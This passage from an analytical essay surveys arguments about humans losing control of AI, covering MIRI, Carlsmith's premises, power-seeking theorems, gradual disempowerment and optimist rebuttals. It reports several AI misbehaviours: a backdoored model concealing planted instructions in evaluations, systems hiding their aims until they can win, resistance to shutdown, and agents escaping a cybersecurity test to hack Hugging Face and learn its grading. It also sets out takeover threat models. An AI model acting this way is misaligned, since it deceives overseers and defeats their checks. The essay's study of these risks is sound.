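The last step in the argument is that people could not repair the first serious failure. Engineers usually learn by building things that fail, but MIRI argues that testing a system too weak to take over reveals little about how it would behave if it were strong enough. It compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse high office by watching them play a board game. To behave well only during tests, a system would have to recognise them, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists this awareness as a separate precondition of the danger. MIRI cites an experiment from January 2024 in which Anthropic researchers trained a model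 with secret instructions, which it did not reveal during evaluations. Because the researchers planted the instructions, the experiment is good evidence that testing can miss a hidden aim but much weaker evidence that hidden aims arise on their own.

MIRI also thinks humans would lose any conflict. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week.

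MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and they want a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. They expect that safe ways of building advanced AI exist in principle, but finding them could take generations. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* defends the milder claim that disaster is likely by default if developers go straight from today's methods to powerful enough systems without specific countermeasures. This leaves much more room for developers to make present methods safe.

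### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware) in the period up to 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and have a fairly accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true.

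| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
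| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event, such as extinction, that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The incentives in premise 2 can exist even if no one wants to build something dangerous for its own sake. In Carlsmith's example, if people want tables and a carpenter can only make flammable ones, the carpenter has an incentive to make flammable tables. The damage in premise 4 is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Governments might still act after a disaster that large, so Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of only 40%.

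Modest changes in the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. If each of the six premises has a probability of 90%, the product is about 53% (0.9⁶). So a person who finds each premise very likely should still think the conclusion only slightly more likely than not. For the product to reach 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 98%.

Carlsmith warns that this way of calculating can mislead. People reluctant to give any premise more than 80% will get at most 26% from six premises but up to 51% from three, even for the same risk. They may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. For instance, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, developers have evidently failed to make them safe and governments have failed to stop them. That should raise the estimate for premise 5. Catastrophe could also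 happen even if some of the premises are false, so he treats the product as a lower bound. As a check, he recast the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

He published these numbers in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and his estimate for premise 2 is now out of date. Most of his doubt about it came from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful, because collections of specialised systems might do the same work. The leading companies are now openly trying to make their models pursue goals, as MIRI notes, and they compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks. His estimate for premise 1 is becoming outdated too. In September 2025, AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) described systems that drafted legal briefs and solved advanced mathematics problems. It is debatable whether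 any current system fully meets Carlsmith's definition, but a 35% chance that such systems will still be infeasible in 2070 now looks far too high.

Setting premises 1 and 2 at 100% and keeping the other estimates unchanged gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. But the other estimates might change too. Carlsmith thought fifty years was a long time to make progress on alignment, and developers may have much less. Premises 3 to 6 remain unsettled, and no AI system has caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

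Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for the premises. In 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to work for Anthropic on the character of its model, Claude. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it isn't a straightforward update of the 5%. He acknowledged that holding shares in Anthropic would be a conflict of interest, though that would probably push his estimate down. He does not think catastrophe is inevitable, since people could hold off building superintelligence until they understand far better how to do it safely.

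Much of the gap between Carlsmith's figures and MIRI's comes from premises 3 to 5. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and a good number of smaller failures to serve as warnings before a very large one. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its aims until it can win. Carlsmith accepts that some systems might behave well long after deployment because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk, but he doesn't assume that all dangerous systems would.

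### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence, and several researchers have tried to give it a mathematical basis. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of the best-known results and finds that they don't establish enough to support the argument.

One of them, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2015, represents the universe as a set of regions. At each step an agent decides how to spend its resources among the regions, and its actions may yield more resources. It aims to maximise the total value it assigns to all the regions. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, it loses nothing by stripping that region of resources. It will do so if it can use those resources better elsewhere, which would be very bad for anyone living in the region.

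Alexander Turner and colleagues published the other result in 2021. They assume only that some reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, governs what the agent does. Suppose an agent can either shut down, or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does better to stay on in the other 18. Staying on keeps more options open, which is useful for most goals.

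Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- many intelligent agents are likely to seek power;
- many are likely to seek so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the claim about permanent disempowerment supports the argument for catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

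He also objects that the models represent agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but give them the minds of simple reward-learners, which is too crude even for describing human thought. He argues that some of the threats have easy technical fixes. The models also leave out the designers, who wouldn't pick one of the 24 distributions at random and might well choose one in which shutting down is best. They usually leave out morality too, although existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

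Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to the last two points because their case doesn't rest on the theorems. If training doesn't reliably instil the goal that designers choose, the designers' good intentions offer little protection, and a system may understand morality without acting on it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this, but insists that they do so rather than assume it. He is right that the burden of proof is on those who make this claim about training. He also points out that an agent doesn't need perfect morals to reject world domination, since most people have imperfect morals and find the prospect unappealing. That is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith finds no reassurance in the history of atrocities by intelligent humans.

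### Whether AI power would disempower people

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power, and asks how this would affect humans. One agent can have power over another without disempowering them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit.

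He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, with food, shelter and friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. This last form is closest to what most writers mean by loss of control. One form can occur without another. For example, people might live comfortably in a civilisation that AI systems run, and so be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

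Bales concludes that AI power might lead to each form of disempowerment, but that the most radical form would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is still speculative. AI systems could control a lot of money and many computers without being able to exclude every human from every important decision. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

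Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the 2025 book, finds the argument weakest at the same point. Many people in the industry accept that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and disagree only about whether developers can give it good goals. The reviewer doubts that it would be so powerful and thinks humans could keep control fairly easily.

MIRI's best answer is the nation of very fast scientists, but research also involves waiting for experiments. If waiting takes up 1% of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest, thinking ten thousand times faster makes the project only about 99 times faster. If waiting takes up 10%, the project is about 10 times faster. MIRI acknowledges this bottleneck and replies that fast thinkers would need fewer experiments because they would plan each one as carefully as space probe designers do. That is plausible,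 and even a 99-fold advantage would be enormous. But nobody knows how many experiments careful thought can replace, so the example of the fast scientists doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would win.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. This is partly fair. MIRI defines superintelligence as substantially surpassing humans in all capacities, including military ones, which makes it nearly true by definition that such a system could defeat us. That leaves doubt about whether anyone can build one. But the definition doesn't determine what the system would aim at, so their conclusion still depends on the argument about training. The review also wrongly says that Yudkowsky and Soares believe research will inevitably produce these machines, when the policy they propose is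 meant to prevent that.

### Whether a misaligned AI would do better to cooperate

Some optimists argue that an AI system with the wrong goals would still gain more by trading with humans than by fighting them. They often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI system gets a video by using 10 joules instead of 20.

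The trade saves the AI system 10 joules. But the person spent 10,000 joules on the video, enough for the AI system to make 500 videos itself. It would therefore gain a thousand times as much by taking the energy, if taking it used no energy. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues more generally that nobody has to trade with people they can force or rob. MIRI recalls that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage may leave humans with work to do without ensuring that they flourish. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, answers most hopes of this kind by arguing that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

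A better argument for cooperation is that a failed takeover could leave an AI system worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that peaceful dealings are worth 10 to the system, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one −100, and that p is the probability of success. An attempt is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above 55%. If a successful takeover is worth just 20, because the system's goals are modest and it already has most of what it can use, p must be above about 92%. So a system that is unsure of winning, or doesn't want much more than it has, may do better to cooperate. It therefore matters a great deal whether Bales is right to doubt that AI systems would seek power insatiably.

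However, p can change. Carlsmith suggests, for instance, that it could change if other misaligned systems have already disrupted society. He doubts that an arrangement in which humans share power with such systems would be stable if the systems had long-term goals. MIRI adds that a superintelligence would have a reason to remove even otherwise harmless humans, because they could threaten it by building a rival. Cooperation is therefore most credible while humans can still seriously damage the systems' interests, and it can't replace alignment if AI systems keep getting stronger.

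### The evidence for the book's claims

Other reviewers focus on how Yudkowsky and Soares support their case. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than their earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that aren't fully explained. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but object that its case is unfalsifiable.

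Parts of the argument are testable. MIRI predicts that AI systems will become more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, and says that OpenAI's o1 model was more tenacious than its predecessors. Researchers can check whether this trend continues, and whether training against bad behaviour removes it or hides it. But MIRI itself says that a theory about how a superintelligence behaves when it could actually take over can only be tested once. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair for this step, and it makes a probability of catastrophe above 90% hard to justify. It doesn't make a very low probability easier to justify, because optimists can't run the test either. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for his premises in 2021, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

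## The view that people will give control away

People could lose control of AI without any AI system trying to take it. In this passive form of loss of control, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better or more cheaply. This requires neither superintelligence nor misaligned AI. Even if every system did what its owner asked, the owners' separate choices might together produce a world that people no longer direct.

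### Giving decisions to better decision-makers

Katja Grace and two co-authors set out a short version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It has five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
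3. AI systems will often be able to make other decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

Their example is driving, where human control may soon be a disadvantage and become rare. People might also hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster or cheaper, even if they aren't wiser.

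Step 3 describes the active form of loss of control, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Step 4 is more doubtful. As Grace and her co-authors acknowledge, people already own software far better than they are at what it does, and it doesn't seem to have disempowered them. For example, a driver who follows a satnav at every turn still chooses the destination and can see whether the car has reached it.

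The page also quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't tell from interviews or trial periods which candidates would look after his interests and which only appear trustworthy. Step 4 is much more plausible for decisions like this, where people can't judge the results themselves. But the child might happen to hire someone honest and do well, so step 5 needs a reason to expect a bad outcome.

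### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, spend, fight and obey. This second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without its people. If AI systems did most of the work, institutions would need people less, and people would find it harder to steer the institutions.

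Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money because somebody pays for her work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do those other jobs too. Employers can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions. If people expect AI to take their jobs, they have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which would make them easier to replace.

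Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, through shares or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions. In the absolute version, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The absolute version also assumes that no humans own those businesses. If some did, they would still be very rich, and the problem would be inequality. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, but governments would presumably have to allow this or fail to prevent it.

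Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs and customs spread only if people hold them and pass them on, so a movement that ruins its members tends to die out with them. AI systems can now write and recommend material, and other AI systems can read it. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and articles that journalists wrote about it became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. This is evidence that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly through AI training. But the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it, so people can also suppress a pattern they notice and dislike.

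Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped to make states more inclusive. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot. AI companies could supply the taxes instead, and AI systems could do much of the policing and predict protests before they grew. The best evidence that this would matter comes from rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, while citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

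Norway is a partial counterexample, because it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was already a democracy, and its government still taxes wages and needs workers. A well-established democracy can evidently survive depending less on its taxpayers, though no democracy has been in a position where it didn't need its people for anything.

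### How losses in one area speed up losses in others

It might seem that these institutions would keep one another in check, since governments regulate companies and voters choose governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between institutions can harm people as easily as protect them. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI could lead to a similar sequence:

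1. Companies replace workers with AI systems, so profits rise and wages fall.
2. The companies spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising.
3. Laws and attitudes change so that replacing people becomes easier.
4. The government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and has less need of workers' support.
5. Workers have less money and less political influence with which to oppose the next round.

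Repairing one institution may also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on the government for money and it no longer depends on them for taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

These are good reasons to doubt that any single remedy would be enough, but they don't show that a combination would fail. Pensioners in rich countries live largely on state payments, yet politicians court them because they vote. People can therefore depend on a government for money without losing their influence over it, at least while elections still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe people can still intervene.

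### Ten firms and their reviewers

Why would people let this happen if they could see it coming? Suppose that ten firms employ people to review the decisions of their AI systems. A firm that gets rid of human review makes a private gain of 2. But each removal costs all ten firms 0.5, including the firm responsible, perhaps because fewer people train as reviewers and mistakes spread between firms. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

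If only one firm removes review, it gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but if all ten do, each ends up with 2 − (10 × 0.5) = −3.

| Firms that remove review | Result for each firm that removes it | Result for each firm that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 9 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −3 | – |

A firm is better off by 1.5 if it removes review, whatever the other firms do. Even the last firm to keep review would get −3 by removing it, instead of −4.5. So all ten remove it, although all ten can read the table and would prefer to be in the top row. This can happen even if the AI systems don't have any goals. Every step is a human choice, but it is hard to say who is to blame because nobody chose the result.

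Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a formal model with the same structure, in which the shared cost is lost customers. A firm saves s on each task that it automates. The workers it lays off then spend less, which costs the whole industry ℓ per task. With N firms, each bears only ℓ/N of this, so a firm has a reason to start automating if

s > ℓ/N,

whereas automation benefits the firms as a group only if s > ℓ. In the example of the reviewers, s is 2, ℓ is 5 and N is 10. Since 2 is more than 0.5 but less than 5, every firm goes ahead and the group loses.

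The model also includes the difficulty of automating each further task, which limits how far firms go. With one set of illustrative values and very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for their own profits. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies and find that voluntary agreements don't hold and that a universal basic income leaves the incentive unchanged. Only a tax on automation equal to the cost each firm imposes on the others fully corrects the incentive. For the ten firms, this tax would be 4.5 per removal, though any charge above 1.5 would stop them.

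The paper is about jobs and spending, and its result depends on displaced workers not finding enough new income. The ten-firm example also depends on its numbers. If each removal cost every firm only 0.1, all ten could remove review and each would be better off by 1. Competition to delegate is therefore harmful only if the shared costs are large enough, and nobody has measured the shared costs of removing human review. But firms do watch one another. In February 2026 Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. AI developers may be in a similar position when they race one another.

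### Selection among AI systems

Competition may also affect which AI systems survive. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve, because natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin identified:

- variation, meaning that individuals differ;
- retention, meaning that new versions resemble earlier ones;
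- differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems can easily meet all three conditions. Developers make many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells. Any trait that helps a system to spread should then become more common, even if nobody wants it. For example, a company is more likely to switch off a system it can easily do without than one it has built its daily operations around, so the second kind lasts longer. Similarly, if one firm tells its system not to break the law and a rival tells its own not to get caught, the rival's system has more options, so it will tend to do better.

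Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compares them to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host.

Weakly constrained AI systems could become the majority with only a small advantage. Suppose they start as 1% of all systems and spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation. Their ratio to other systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so they become the majority after about 49 generations, or about four years if a new version comes out every month. But if buyers and inspectors rejected one in five of these systems in each generation, the factor would be 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and they would gradually disappear.

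The result therefore depends on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose traits such as docility. A plain-language version of the paper adds that Lewontin's conditions don't specify whether selection is blind or guided. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even a ruthless market may not favour selfish systems. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

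Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment. They think AI systems that can evolve may soon emerge. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the dangerous scenario is further away than they suggest. Both sides accept that it matters a great deal whether people control how AI systems reproduce. Agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running would be a step towards losing that control.

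Breeders can also choose badly. People have bred dogs that struggle to breathe because buyers liked their flat faces. Hendrycks expects something similar with AI, since a system that only appears useful, or tells users what they want to hear, may sell as well as an honest one. He also points out that developers have already given up some safety for performance. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Its successors taught themselves to play and played better, but people understand much less about how they choose their moves. This shows that competition can remove a useful safeguard, but not that the systems have become selfish. Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination between people could prevent the process.

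### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the danger and omit reactions that might slow or reverse it. People have often organised against technologies that threatened their work. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better placed to organise than earlier ones because many are highly skilled.

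He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter laws on AI and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can closely control how companies deploy the technology. He therefore thinks a single, worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI, possibly long before anyone builds it. The prediction of disaster could then help prevent it, because such an upheaval might stop AI development.

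The complaint about feedback is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider redistribution, regulation and cultural resistance, and give reasons why these might fail. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict, apart from suggesting that AI surveillance could suppress it.

Jedlička's historical examples of resistance are only partly encouraging. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may remove that need, so resistance is likely to work best early on. Differences between countries might not last either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which hold back will become poorer and weaker than those which don't. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.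 His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but it gives little assurance that resistance would succeed.

### Owners, voters and regulators

People can change the incentives without a revolt while they still own the companies, elect governments and write the rules. The ten firms would all keep their reviewers if a regulator charged them 2 for removing review, and they would have good reason to lobby for the charge.

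Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by getting round it. If AI improved until removing review was worth 6 to a firm instead of 2, the charge would have to be more than 5.5. But each firm would then be ahead by 1 even if all ten removed review, so the rule would need some other justification, such as preventing harm to the public. Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landed aristocrats, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Their power passed to other people, so the example shows only that wealth may not protect its present owners.

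They also suggest faster democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and regular measurement of how much influence people still have, using figures such as the share of GDP that comes from AI. Measurement is important because losses may be small and hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect a gradual loss of human control until they had already ceded authority. It also says that the concept of gradual loss of control still needs a formal framework. Nobody can yet say what level of human influence would be too low to recover from.

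### Delegation that people can reverse

Delegation also may not count as loss of control if people can reverse it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. People routinely delegate without meeting these conditions, as when patients let surgeons operate on them. *Who's in Charge* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, similarly holds that deferring to an AI system isn't disempowering in itself. Whether it disempowers someone depends on other things, such as whether they end up with a distorted view of reality or make value judgements that aren't really their own.

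A society could therefore let AI systems make nearly all its decisions and still be in control, as long as it could take back the power to make them. This answers the simplest version of Grace's argument, in which control of the future follows directly from making most of the decisions.

But delegation that is reversible at first may not stay that way. If all ten firms restored human review, each would go from −3 back to 0, so restoring it would be worth up to 3 to each firm. Suppose that it costs each firm 1 at first, when the former reviewers are still looking for work. Ten years later, the cost has risen to 4 because most of them have retired and universities have stopped teaching the subject. The firms are still legally free to restore human review and wish they had never given it up, but bringing it back now costs more than it is worth.

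Even then, a government could pay the difference if the danger were serious enough. Control would be lost in the strict sense only if no one could afford the cost, or if the people with the authority to act depended on the same systems for their information and revenue. Governments and companies can check for these conditions while reversal is still cheap, for example by regularly running an essential service without its AI systems for a day.

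## The view that control can be kept

Many people who think that humans can keep control of AI also expect it to become very capable. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), that extinction by AI is like an alien invasion, possible but too unlikely to worry about. The comparison is a weak argument, because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here. Other optimists expect people to stay in control because AI systems will have no wish to dominate, faults will show while the systems are still weak, and institutions and other AI systems will limit the damage. These are mostly reasons to think that P(lost if built) is low, and few of them require AI progress to stop.

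### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people expect intelligent machines to want power because intelligence and ambition go together in humans. Our ancestors lived in groups and competed for rank, so evolution gave us a wish to survive and to dominate. AI systems have no such history, so on this view they will have these drives only if somebody builds them in.

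The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and the end has to come from somewhere else, so a machine could be brilliant without wanting to conquer anything. He also thinks the usual disaster stories contradict themselves. They require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what people meant by a simple request.

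Today's language models support Pinker's point about simple requests, because they are good at working out what people mean. But MIRI worries that a system may understand what people want without caring about it. Instrumental convergence could also lead a machine without a survival instinct to resist being switched off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee would resist because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. In a 2019 online debate with Russell and others, LeCun answered that designers would put safeguards into the robot's objective and add more if it misbehaved in unforeseen ways.

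This answer would be good if designers wrote the objective, but today's systems are grown, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it. A network may also pick up human drives without having evolved, since it learns from what humans write. Mounk mentions the suggestion that AI systems might take ideas from science fiction about machines that seize power.

The optimists can reply that nobody has to build AI this way. LeCun has proposed systems that plan their actions to satisfy explicit objectives, including guardrails that engineers write. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre then at Oxford, Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services for particular tasks. He argues that AI can speed up AI research without an agent that transforms itself. Some pessimists agree about such designs, including Aguirre, who writes in *Keep The Future Human* that AI tools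 are probably manageable in principle and could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

Safe designs may well exist, but companies are competing to sell agents and aren't limiting themselves to those designs. LeCun's guardrails would still require engineers to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it. The argument from evolution shows that an intelligent machine need not seek power, but it is much weaker evidence that the machines companies are training now won't.

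### Correcting each generation before the next

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail early, while its mistakes did little damage. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory.

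Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that learning through practice and correction is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, but took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could go in each round. Companies that hurried often did badly. Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. They think that safety helped to cause Waymo's success.

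A handful of companies is a small sample, and proponents of this view themselves raise social media as a counterexample. Correction works best for faults that people notice quickly and can trace. When a car crashes, it is easy to see whose car it was, but when a recommendation algorithm harms society, even researchers disagree about how much of the harm it caused, so the company has less reason to fix it.

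The more serious objection is that if superintelligence does pose an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. If a system hid its aims until it could win, as MIRI expects, its good record in small tests would not be evidence that it was safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers have several advantages over a deceptive system. They can examine its internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and place further defences outside the system. Researchers may also get better at detecting deception as AI improves. The value of examining a model's internals depends on how well developers can interpret what they find, and at present they understand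 their models poorly.

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides new evidence. Hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and tools, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the case in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They count it in favour of what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their tracks.

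That is what one would expect if warnings come before disasters, but MIRI would also expect it of systems too weak to win, and people can't count the systems that successfully hid their behaviour. The incident is good evidence that some warnings come early, but it can't show that one will come before every serious failure. A warning also helps only if developers change what they do. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is still unclear whether this one will lead to meaningful changes, and they treat the answer as a test of their own framework.

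### Capability, power and slow adoption

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that people should treat it as a powerful tool instead of as a new species. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. An extremely capable system has little power if nobody gives it money, permissions or access to machinery. They would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful than try to make powerful systems behave well, as alignment researchers do.

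They argue that people will have time to do this because technologies spread slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early adoption figures may overstate how much faster AI is spreading than older technologies did. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had taken up generative AI, compared with 20% who took up personal computers within three. But computers were expensive, and many people who have tried a chatbot use it very little.

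During this time, they expect organisations to develop many kinds of control. They think that having a person approve every action rarely works, because the person either starts approving actions without checking them or makes the firm too slow to compete. They would rather limit each system's permissions and monitor it automatically, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also suggests. Their other controls include audits, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse its actions.

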